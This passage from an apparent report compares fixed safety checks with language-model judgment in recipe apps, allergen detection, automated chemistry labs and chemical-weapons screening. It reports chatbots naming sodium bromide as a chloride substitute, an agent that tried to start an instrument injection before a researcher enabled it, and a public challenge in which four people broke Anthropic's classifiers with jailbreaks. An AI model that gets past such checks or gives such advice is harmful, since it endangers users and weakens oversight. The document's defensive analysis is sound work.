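Shoppers can't use foods missing from the list, which is a drawback in a tool meant for odd leftovers. Before the change, Supermarket News' *Using Stick-Tech To Help New Zealand Save Money* praised the bot's suggestions for less obvious ingredients, such as "Kewpie Chicken Rice". The list also needed updating. Foodstuffs' *Ham-azing! PAK'nSAVE's Savey Meal-bot gets a Christmassy update* announced the addition of turkey, ham, brandy snaps and pavlova. People kept using the bot despite the restriction. It had produced about 35,000 recipes by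 the time of the scandal and 92,978 by Christmas, though the publicity may have helped. Pak'nSave retired it in March 2025.

A less strict version would let people type, check each entry against a food database, and ask again when nothing matches. It would have to match the whole phrase, because matching single words would accept "ant poison-flavoured jelly" as jelly. *From Prediction to Intervention* (2026) applies a similar check to a model's output. The model proposes changes to a meal to control the eater's blood sugar, and a fixed filter compares the energy and portions with set limits. If a proposed food isn't in the database, the filter marks those limits as unverifiable instead of assuming the food meets them.

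Checking the output matters because a model can add ingredients the user didn't enter. Gizmodo's reporter found that the Meal-bot sometimes added bread or milk. Milk would pass a check against a list of foods, but it could put someone with a milk allergy in the hospital.

### From a recipe line to an allergen

An allergen check has to parse each line of the recipe to separate the ingredient from the quantity and preparation, map the ingredient to a food, and then map the food to an allergen. Most checkers would take their list of allergens from the law. US law lists nine: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and sesame. The European Union lists fourteen, adding celery, mustard, lupin, molluscs and sulphites, and extending wheat to all cereals that contain gluten.

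A chickpea salad shows how this works:

| Recipe line | What it contains | US allergens | EU allergens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 g chickpeas | Chickpeas | None | None |
| 2 celery sticks | Celery | None | Celery |
| 3 tbsp tahini | Ground sesame seeds | Sesame | Sesame |
| 1 tbsp Worcestershire sauce | Vinegar, molasses, anchovies, tamarind, spices | Fish | Fish, plus gluten cereals if the vinegar is malt vinegar |
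| Juice of 1 lemon | Lemon | None | None |

A recipe that lists tahini and Worcestershire sauce can contain sesame and fish even though a search for those two words finds nothing. A checker can map tahini to sesame in one lookup, but Worcestershire sauce takes two because the checker must expand it into its ingredients before it can map anchovies to fish. If the database stores the sauce as a single condiment with no ingredients, the checker will miss the fish.

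Word searches also raise false alarms, since "egg" matches eggplant and "milk" matches coconut milk. Fixing this with rules about negation creates new errors. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), which also tests its method on recipes, counts an allergen as present if the ingredient list names it with no negating word within 80 characters of the first mention. If "no" is one of those words, the rule will treat "peanut butter (no added sugar)" as free of peanuts. That error may be tolerable when labeling thousands of recipes for research, but not when deciding what an allergic child can eat.

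A language model can help compile the table that links foods to allergens. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) describes a system in which a model fills in each ingredient's record and fixed rules check it for contradictions, such as a measurable amount of a nutrient that the record marks as absent. The system sends contradictions back for repair, using new evidence from the web, and leaves the hardest ones to a person. The rules would miss an error that is consistent throughout a record, such as the model leaving anchovies out of Worcestershire sauce everywhere.

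### What the recipe leaves out

Even a perfect table can't show what is in a particular bottle of Worcestershire sauce. Lea & Perrins, the best-known brand, contains malt vinegar made from barley in its British version and distilled white vinegar in its American one. Vegan brands leave out the anchovies. Unless the recipe names a product, the checker has to either flag every allergen the sauce might contain, which will cause some false alarms, or ask the user to look at the label.

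*Generative AI in Precision Nutrition* describes the Food Label Analyzer, which extracts the ingredient list from a photo and has a language model grade each ingredient for people with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. For allergies, it would be safer to still extract the list from the photo but look up each ingredient in a table instead of having the model grade it.

Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. *Unexpected Cow's Milk Proteins in a "Vegan" Easter Egg* reports a case of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, caused by milk proteins in a product whose label implied it had none. An ingredient lookup would not have caught that, and it can't detect a shared fryer or a knife just used on peanut butter. A checker can only add a general caution about cross-contamination.

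The legal lists leave out many allergens. Some people are allergic to chickpeas, which are on neither the American list nor the European one. In *A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling*, 11% of 1,080 Canadian respondents, who were allergic adults or parents of allergic children, reported an allergy to fruit, which isn't on Canada's list of priority allergens. A checker should therefore work from the user's own allergies. It will have less information about unlisted allergens, because the law also determines what manufacturers must declare. For example, an American label can list celery seed simply as "spices".

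Knowing the user's allergies also reduces false alarms. The Easter egg report cites European estimates that 0.8% of people have an egg allergy confirmed by a food challenge test, the highest figure for any allergen it lists. An egg warning shown to everyone would be irrelevant to more than 99% of readers, who would learn to skip it as doctors skip drug-allergy alerts. *PAM* (2025), which trains classifiers on written policies, includes an example policy that requires every response about food to mention possible allergens, even when the user has only asked for something "sweet and creamy".

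### How language models do with allergies and diets

A language model can connect tahini with sesame without a lookup table, and it can take kitchen practices into account. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs for Meal-Level Personalized Nutrition Management* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers added "seafood allergy" to a user's record and asked for British meals. The system suggested dishes such as roast chicken and cottage pie, and advised the user to ask for no Worcestershire sauce, no fish stock and a separate fryer. Most rule-based checkers would not do as well, but this is a single example and gives no error rate.

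Few published tests count how often recent models put an allergen into a recipe meant to exclude it. The best-known study is an old one, *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, in which Niszczota and Rybicka examined 56 diets that ChatGPT wrote for imaginary people with food allergies. Most were safe, but *Large language models in clinical nutrition* notes that ChatGPT included almond milk in a nut-free diet. A lookup would have caught this easily because the drink's name includes the word "almond".

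*Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) used a language model to score the allergen safety of recipes in which other models had substituted ingredients. A grader that misses the anchovies in Worcestershire sauce would give full marks to a "fish-free" recipe containing it. The paper lists reliable substitution as a priority for future work.

Newer tests suggest that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't always apply it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests whether AI assistants use facts they stored about a user in earlier conversations. In one example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks about macarons, which are made with almond flour, without mentioning the allergy. When the researchers put the allergy directly into the model's input, GPT-5-mini warned that macarons were unsafe and offered a nut-free alternative. A system that had to retrieve the allergy from memory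 failed to apply it, although it answered correctly when the question was direct. A rule-based checker that compares every recipe with a saved allergy list avoids this failure, because it doesn't have to recognize that a question about macarons is relevant to a nut allergy before checking the list.

AI models are also weak on cross-contamination. The Celiac Disease Foundation's *Can AI Be Trusted for Celiac Disease Education* (2026) summarizes a study in which four gastroenterologists and two dietitians reviewed three models' answers about celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Between 13% and 24% of the answers contained errors, depending on the model, and all three models did worse on preventing cross-contact with gluten. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini 2.0, is now well out of date.

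People may not notice such errors. In a study that The Doctor's Channel's *The AAAAI 2026 Updates Channel* summarizes, evaluators generally preferred ChatGPT's and Grok's answers about food allergies to those of board-certified allergists, mainly because they were more detailed and complete. This is some evidence that chatbots can teach people about allergies, but weaker evidence that their answers are safe, since one wrong ingredient can matter more than many correct details.

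Some studies have checked chatbots against food databases for diets where the danger depends on the amount eaten. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama plan meals for 50 patients with kidney failure. These patients must limit potassium and phosphorus because their bodies can't clear the excess. The researchers counted a chatbot's nutrient figure as accurate if it was within 10% of the value in government databases.

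| Chatbot | Calories accurate | Potassium accurate | Phosphorus accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude | 38% | 10% | 12% |
| Gemini | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama | 12% | 20% | 6% |

All four tended to understate potassium and phosphorus, which is the dangerous kind of error for these patients. The databases are a fairer standard here than in the tests of drug interactions, because laboratories can measure how much potassium a food contains.

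More recent models have trouble with amounts too. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 in February 2026 on phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder. People who have it can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, so they need enough for growth but not much more. Each model wrote two one-day plans for each of eight imaginary patients. When the researchers recalculated the nutrients with separate software, 36 of the 48 plans provided less phenylalanine than the patient's prescription. The models' own nutrient figures showed no significant bias on average, but the figures for individual plans were often far from the recalculated values. Software that looks up each food and totals the nutrients could catch these errors before anyone used the plan.

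### The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide

Some dangerous food advice doesn't come as a recipe. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

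The man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced it with sodium bromide that he bought online. Bromide salts were once common in sedatives, and bromide poisoning may have caused up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. The man told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors add that this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

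They never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but could not establish what he had asked, whether he had mentioned food, or whether the reply had included a warning. Later accounts are more definite than this evidence supports. For example, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested the swap when he was looking for a healthier alternative to table salt.

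The doctors themselves asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. After the case became public, reporters at 404 Media tried the same question, as Al-Sibai recounts in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself*. ChatGPT's reply included sodium bromide and a request for more context, but still no warning. These tests show that the question alone could produce a dangerous answer, but they don't show that the man asked it.

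A list of permitted foods would have blocked sodium bromide in a recipe app, but a general chatbot can't refuse to mention everything inedible. An allergen table or a list of explosive or toxic mixtures would not have helped, since sodium bromide is not an allergen and does not react dangerously with food. A rule against naming it at all would block sound advice about cleaning hot tubs and about treating epileptic dogs, which vets sometimes give bromide.

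A narrower rule might have worked. When a user asks for a substitute for something people eat, the rule could require every suggestion to be on a list of foods, or the answer to include a warning not to eat it, so nobody would have had to foresee bromide. But the checker would have to recognize that "chloride" might mean table salt, which requires either a very broad list of synonyms or a model's judgment about why the user is asking.

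If the man said that he wanted to change his diet, a model attentive to his purpose should have caught the problem, and could have told him that chloride is an essential nutrient he shouldn't try to eliminate, which no lookup would have done. If he asked only what can replace chloride, the model could not have known that he planned to eat the replacement. Asking about his purpose would have helped only if the model asked before naming bromide, since he could have stopped reading once he had a name to search for. The model could also have answered the chemistry question and added one sentence, unnecessary for a chemist, warning that bromide is poisonous as a substitute for salt.

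## Incompatible chemicals in automated laboratories

A chemistry laboratory can't restrict itself to harmless ingredients, as a recipe app can by accepting only foods, because much of what it stocks is dangerous. Two routine supplies can also become far more dangerous when mixed, like the bleach and ammonia in the supermarket bot's drink, or hydrochloric acid and bleach, which release chlorine.

Chemists use tables of incompatible substances to avoid dangerous reactions. In self-driving laboratories, robots carry out experiments and software, increasingly a language model, selects the next step. The tables matter more there because nobody may be watching when a robot mixes chemicals.

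### How a reactivity table works

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes a free database called CAMEO Chemicals. NOAA's *About CAMEO Chemicals* describes it as a tool that emergency responders and planners use to predict hazards such as explosions and toxic fumes.

Listing every dangerous pair of chemicals is impractical. Johnson and Farr's *CRW 2.0* describes the table behind the database in about 2007, when the database covered more than 6,000 chemicals. Those make up to 18 million pairs, many of which have little or no information available. The designers therefore sorted the chemicals into reactive groups, whose members have similar structures and tend to react in similar ways, and recorded hazards for pairs of groups. NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* now lists 68 groups, which make 2,346 pairs, counting each group paired with itself.

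To check hydrochloric acid against bleach, the software finds the groups that each belongs to. The acid is a strong non-oxidizing acid, and NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* for sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, lists it as a strong oxidizing agent. The software looks up that pair of groups and returns "incompatible", "caution" or "compatible", along with the predicted hazards. Some substances, such as acrolein, which is both an aldehyde and an unsaturated hydrocarbon, belong to more than one group, and the software has to check each of them.

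To fill in the table, NOAA's staff picked four to ten representative compounds for each group and searched the chemical literature for accidents and known reactions, but did no laboratory work. Two documented reactions were usually enough to mark a pair of groups as hazardous. For acids and oxidizing agents, they found reports of hydrochloric acid releasing chlorine when mixed with hydrogen peroxide or potassium permanganate. The resulting entry applies to every acid and oxidizer in the two groups, including pairs that nobody has tested.

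This gives the table much better coverage than a list of individual pairs, but it also produces false alarms. The 2007 version listed at least one hazard for 540 pairs of groups, more than half of all possible pairs. Johnson and Farr could link only 297 of these to a published source. They kept undocumented warnings from earlier versions unless they found a compelling reason to drop them, and they concede that the false alarm rate was still high. Their incentives were probably similar to those of the hospital committees that keep adding drug alerts.

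Johnson and Farr also set out the table's limits, most of which follow from its design:

| What the table assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Only two substances meet | It misses reactions that need a third substance or a catalyst |
| Both are pure or concentrated | It raises false alarms about dilute solutions |
| The temperature is below 100°C and the pressure below 3 atmospheres | It misses reactions that need more heat or pressure |
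| Only the first reaction matters | It doesn't check whether the products react with anything else |
| Each substance behaves like the rest of its group | It misses reactions peculiar to molecules with several reactive parts |

Substances missing from the database are another problem. NOAA lets users choose a reactive group for an unlisted chemical, and AIChE's *CRW Overview* explains that companies can add their own products to the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a companion program that makes the same kind of prediction. Both options require someone who knows the chemistry. But NOAA also has a group for chemicals with too little information to classify, so the software can distinguish an unknown substance from a harmless one.

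The table's assumptions fit accidental spills better than planned syntheses. Chemists often heat mixtures above 100°C and add catalysts, and the table doesn't cover those conditions. Chemists also want many of their chemicals to react, so a checker that blocked every incompatible pair would stop much of a laboratory's normal work.

Upkeep is lighter than for a drug database, because known chemicals don't change how they react. According to NOAA's *CAMEO Chemicals Development History*, the number of reactive groups rose from 47 to 64 in 2013 and to 68 in 2016, and each time the staff had to update group assignments across the whole database. The last reactivity update it lists is from July 2018. *Expanded Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW4) for determining chemical compatibility* describes the work as a partnership between NOAA, the Dow Chemical Company, industry bodies and volunteers. Users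 can correct predictions with their own experimental data, according to JNIOSH's *CRW Manual*, a Japanese guide to the worksheet. That should reduce false alarms, but each site then has to maintain its own corrections.

### From a written rule to a blocked pour

A robot needs a check before every movement, and it needs more rules than a table of incompatible pairs contains. Laboratories keep many of those rules, such as how hot a liquid may get or which step must come first, in manuals written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model once, in advance, to translate such rules into a form that a program can enforce. Fixed code then makes every safety decision while the robot is working.

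Their own example is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite. The model converts the sentence into six fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
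| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

LabGuard then turns the fields into a monitor, a small program that watches for one kind of violation. It uses the rule's type to select a ready-made check from a library and the other fields to configure that check. If a required field is missing, a substance is unknown or the library has no suitable check, LabGuard rejects the rule. Rejecting it is safer than enforcing a garbled version, but leaves the hazard unguarded until somebody fixes the translation.

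Suppose the robot's controller proposes to pour hydrochloric acid from a flask into a beaker of bleach. The monitor switches on because the action is a pour. It reads the contents of both containers from LabGuard's running record of the laboratory, then checks whether either substance is on the other's list of incompatible substances. If so, LabGuard blocks the pour before it starts and logs the event.

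This lookup is cruder than NOAA's because it lists individual substances instead of reactive groups. The robot could still pour the acid into potassium permanganate, which also releases chlorine, unless somebody had entered that pair. Using reactive groups would catch such pairs but also produce false alarms like NOAA's.

The check also depends on an accurate record of what each container holds, which a simulator can keep perfectly but a real laboratory can't. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed design for safer automated laboratories, describes a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass, so the instrument did not distinguish them, and the system carried on as if the synthesis had worked. The error ruined the experiment but caused no accident. Any later safety check, however, would have relied on an incorrect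 record of the contents.

### What the replay test measured

Yang and colleagues tested the monitors on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. The unsafe ones covered seven kinds of hazard. They compared hand-labeled rules with rules translated by text patterns or by a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model.

| Who or what translated the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | Missed through translation errors | Missed for lack of a monitor type | False alarms, of 30 |
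|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 34 | 20 | 16 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 41 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| People | 54 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

All three versions missed the same 16 scenarios because LabGuard's library had no monitor for the hazards involved, such as reactions that give off heat. The hand-labeled rules caught all 54 scenarios for which a monitor existed, so the other 13 of the model's 29 misses were translation errors. Even perfect translation would have left the catch rate at 77%, because somebody has to write the missing monitors before the remaining scenarios can be caught.

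The model-translated rules had a precision of 85% in a test where 70% of the scenarios were unsafe, but their precision would be much lower if unsafe scenarios were rare. They wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 safe scenarios, or 23%. If only one pour in a hundred were dangerous, about one warning in 40 would be correct at the same rates. Even the hand-labeled rules wrongly flagged 13% of the safe scenarios.

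Thirty scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, though, and the researchers may have made them deliberately difficult. In ordinary simulated tasks, LabGuard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of the robot's control steps. But a single pouring attempt in one experiment took about 500 steps, so at 0.3%, the rate for ordinary pouring, LabGuard would intervene once or twice per attempt. Many of those interventions may be small corrections to the arm's movement rather than blocked pours.

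Even with no guard, the test counts 7 of the unsafe scenarios as caught, so a few presumably end safely for reasons unrelated to any monitor. Up to 7 of each version's catches may therefore not be due to its rules.

The catch rate also barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.2%, when the rules came from a kind of source missing from the model's training data, even though the model's score for stating the condition correctly fell from 87.5 to 20.4 out of 100. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because the monitor mainly needs to switch on for the right actions, after which the ready-made check largely determines the verdict. This fits the acid example, where the verdict depends on the list of incompatible substances, however the model words the condition. Much of the safety therefore comes from checks and lists that the researchers had already written.

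### A guard compared with another guard

LabGuard's main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated runs when the rules were translated better. Both sets of runs had a guard, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of adding one.

| Translator | Runs with an unsafe event |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 39.5% |
| Text patterns | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, without fine-tuning | 32.4% |
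| LabGuard's final version | 23.8% |

The small model did worse than text patterns until the researchers fine-tuned it. The final version, which also uses patterns to help identify substances, improves on patterns alone by about 10 percentage points. This gain is useful, but each translator's results varied by six to nine points depending on which kind of source the researchers held back from training.

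LabGuard's own safety layer logs the unsafe events, so the count may miss any hazard the layer has no monitor for. If the 16 uncovered scenarios from the replay test had occurred in these runs, they would probably have counted as safe.

One smaller experiment compared a guard with no guard, using a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behavior. A separate program then counted violations in the recorded movements. The full guard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the robot completed 40% of its pours, up from 10%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from a filter that restricts how the arm moves. That filter reduced violations to 0.9 by itself, while no other part of the guard reduced them below 1.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting a robot's movements than for checking its chemistry.

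All these tests took place in a simulated laboratory called LabUtopia. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not establish safety in a real laboratory, where sensors are noisy and equipment drifts out of calibration.

### How well models recognize laboratory hazards

Learned judgment could fill some of the gaps in a library of monitors. A language model doesn't need a separate program for each type of hazard, and might well warn about a reaction that gives off heat even if nobody has written a rule for it.

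Two benchmarks test this kind of judgment. LabSafety Bench, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, uses laboratory scenarios to test how well models identify hazards, evaluate procedures and choose responses to emergencies. No model tested exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. LABSHIELD, from March 2026, uses images as well as text and includes planning, which makes it closer to the work of a model that directs a robot.

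*Safe-SDL* cites LabSafety Bench as evidence that laboratories need safeguards outside the model. The conclusion is sensible, but benchmark scores are weak evidence for it because they go out of date quickly. The models in LabSafety Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. A stronger reason for outside safeguards is that even a model with an excellent average score can fail on a particular pour, and nobody can predict which one by inspecting the model beforehand.

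The benchmarks don't show which kind of check works better. LabSafety Bench's 70% and LabGuard's 59% catch rate come from different tasks, and Yang and colleagues did not test a language model that reviews each proposed action directly. Running such a model on the same 100 scenarios would show how many of the 16 uncovered hazards it recognizes and how many of the 54 covered ones it misses.

In the pouring experiment, the robot took about 20 control steps per second, far too many for a language model to review each one. The model could instead review the plan before the robot started, while fixed code checked each movement.

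### Letting a model propose and fixed services authorize

A laboratory can use a model's knowledge without relying on its caution by letting it propose actions while fixed software decides which ones go ahead. In *Safe-SDL*'s version, a language model plans the experiment and a separate program, the safety kernel, authorizes each operation. An operation goes through six stages:

1. The model submits a request, and the system logs it with the model's reasoning.
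2. The system reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. A detailed simulation of the laboratory runs the operation from start to finish.
4. The kernel compares the whole simulated course with fixed safety limits.
5. If the operation passes, the equipment carries it out, and stops if the sensor readings depart too far from the simulation.
6. The system confirms the result and releases the equipment.

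In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, the model plans to add all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300°C, more than the reactor can handle, so the kernel rejects the plan and prompts the model to add the catalyst more slowly. The model then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel approves. NOAA's table would not predict this hazard because it leaves out catalysts. LabGuard had no monitor for reactions that give off heat.

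The equipment also needs limits that apply during an operation. *Safe-SDL* sets these with a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller must keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −*γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant, so *h* can fall only slowly as it nears zero.

For a reactor that must stay below 80°C, *h* could be 80 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature. The rule then limits the reactor's warming rate to *γ*(80 − *T*). With *γ* set to 0.1 per minute, the limit is 1°C per minute at 70°C and 0.2°C per minute at 78°C. If the model's command would heat the reactor faster than this, the controller makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the rule.

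This works only if the controller can slow the heating. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no command will satisfy the rule, so the simulation has to detect the danger beforehand. The simulation needs accurate data on how much heat the reaction releases and how quickly, which may not exist for a new reaction. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative limits until experiments supply the data.

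The design is plausible, but *Safe-SDL* offers little evidence of how well it works. It presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention without giving measurements from a real reactor, and it reports no catch rate or false alarm rate. It leaves deployment results to future versions.

### An agent with limited authority over a real instrument

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Toronto researchers Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested the same separation on a real instrument. They had an AI agent choose which samples to analyze from a plate of 28. Chemists had prepared the plate by hand to find out which oxidant, and how much of it, best converts the compound p-toluidine into a dye. The agent could read and interpret the data, but it had to send every measurement request through software it could not bypass.

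A researcher first approved the goal, the samples the agent could choose, the measuring method, the amount to inject and the maximum number of injections. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. The software checked each request against these limits and confirmed that the sample existed, the instrument was free and the method was on its approved list.

The agent made 465 calls to its software tools during the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

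| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent kept repeating an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Most of these refusals prevented wasted or conflicting measurements. In the clearest test of its authority, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had enabled it. The software blocked the injection, and the agent posted a request for the researcher. The agent never submitted an unapproved method. But nobody tried to make it misbehave, so the experiment can't show what share of dangerous requests the checks would stop.

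The limits left the agent enough freedom to be useful. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analyzing 16 results. Liu and colleagues later replayed the saved measurements in simulated campaigns, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the agent. The model typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, versus an average of 14.5 in random order. It identified that sample in every campaign that allowed at least eight injections. The team ran no more than three campaigns at each injection limit, all on data from one plate, and did not compare the agent with standard optimization software.

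In the most revealing failure, people bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface did not allow changes to an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the campaign's record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change was unnecessary. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign and did not count toward either limit. The agent could not change its own limits, but the limits still depended on how well the lab controlled changes made by people.

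Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. It blocks new requests but lets a running injection finish. That may be acceptable for an instrument that only takes measurements, but not for a robot that is pouring the wrong chemical.

Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical, because the checks control which requests reach the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. Adding a reactivity table would not be simple. The chemists deliberately combined p-toluidine, an aromatic amine, with strong oxidizers such as potassium permanganate, and NOAA's table would very likely mark that pair as incompatible. But each reaction was only 0.2 milliliters and used dilute solutions, so the warning would probably have been a false alarm. A useful checker would have to account for amounts and concentrations, or let a chemist approve a reaction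 at a specific scale while still blocking the same two chemicals in larger quantities.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding an AI agent that specializes in chemical safety to assess the hazards before the researcher approves a campaign. The agent could consider the scale and purpose of an experiment, which a table of incompatible pairs leaves out, and the researcher would still have time to question its assessment before anything reached the instrument.

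## Controlled-chemical lists and trained classifiers against misuse

Some people want help making a chemical weapon and will hide that purpose from any check, whereas nobody in the Toronto laboratory was trying to fool the software. Customs services guard against such people with lists of controlled chemicals, a kind of curated database, while AI companies rely heavily on trained classifiers. An opponent can study either check, fail and try something else, so average scores on fixed tests mean less here than they do for drug interactions or allergens.

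### How a control list identifies a chemical

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons completely, has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedules*, each schedule has one part for warfare agents and another for the precursors used to make them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, while Schedule 3 contains some that industry makes in large quantities.

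The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) explains why customs officers struggle to compare a shipment's paperwork with these lists. One chemical can have many names, just as acetaminophen is also called paracetamol. The American Chemical Society assigns each substance a registry number, which avoids that problem, but variants of a chemical have their own numbers. Ibuprofen and its sodium salt have different numbers, although both are the same painkiller to a patient.

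Matching by structure, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms and bonds, covers more:

| What the checker compares | What one entry on the list covers |
|---|---|
| Name | One name of one chemical |
| Registry number | One chemical or variant, whatever its name |
| Structure | One chemical under any name or number, plus its variants if the software allows for them |
| Structural family | Every chemical with the same core and permitted attachments |

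Several entries in Schedule 1 describe families of chemicals. Each defines a fixed core of atoms and the groups that may attach to it, so a single entry can cover a potentially infinite number of chemicals, including ones nobody has made. A list of names can't do that, which matters for AI systems that design molecules because their output may be new.

A trained chemist needs some time to decide whether a chemical belongs to a family, and most customs officers have no such training. The compliance tool automates the decision. A research group at American University built the prototype on commercial chemistry software and filled its database with the structures of every chemical and family on eight control lists. The user enters a name, a registry number or a drawing, and the software converts it to a structure, standardizes that structure and searches the database for a match. The treaty's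 enforcement body also offers a database, but that one lists the known members of each family individually.

Tests in 2022 showed that the prototype could do this quickly "under the right circumstances". Its weaknesses were in extraction and normalisation, the same two steps that lose drug names. It couldn't pick the chemical out of an export form, and testers often had to consult other databases before it could turn a name into a structure. The Stimson Center concluded that front-line officers could not use it as it stood. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* reports that Canada's defense research agency also tried it that year. Neither account gives a catch rate or a false alarm rate, so the case for structural matching rests mostly on how the method works, not on measured results.

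### What a list of substances can't judge

A match shows that a chemical is on a list, but not why someone wants it. Many listed precursors also have legitimate uses, and delaying a shipment costs the exporter money, so customs officers are expected to have a good reason to do so. A chatbot has the same problem, but it has only what the user typed, without shipping papers, a company name or a destination.

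A list is also a poor guide to which text is dangerous. A checker that blocked any output naming an individually listed chemical would block the treaty's own annex, along with history lessons and first-aid advice that mention one. It would also miss answers that help with a dangerous project without naming a listed chemical, because much of the difficulty lies in technique.

Biology is harder still, because even an expert who knew exactly what a user was doing might not be able to tell whether the purpose was good. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI company Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

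### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, in which a single strategy works on nearly every question in a field, because a person without expertise would need help with many steps.

The classifiers start from a written policy, the "constitution", that describes permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives sample categories for chemical weapons. The forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while the permitted ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Most of these categories describe activities, which a list of substances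 can't specify.

Training then takes four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and recasts some in the style of known attacks.
3. A model generates further attacks, and the researchers add a pool of harmless questions from contractors.
4. The researchers train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs.

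The input classifier screens the user's request. After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Training penalizes wrong estimates at every point in an answer, so the classifier learns to recognize a harmful answer before it is complete.

As with other trained classifiers, changing the policy means retraining, in this case on newly generated examples.

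### What attackers managed in 2025

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break a prototype. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

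In automated tests of an improved version, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

A public challenge in February 2025 had less reassuring results. Over seven days, 339 people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

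The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, it showed that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks does not mean determined people will fail.

### The 2026 successor

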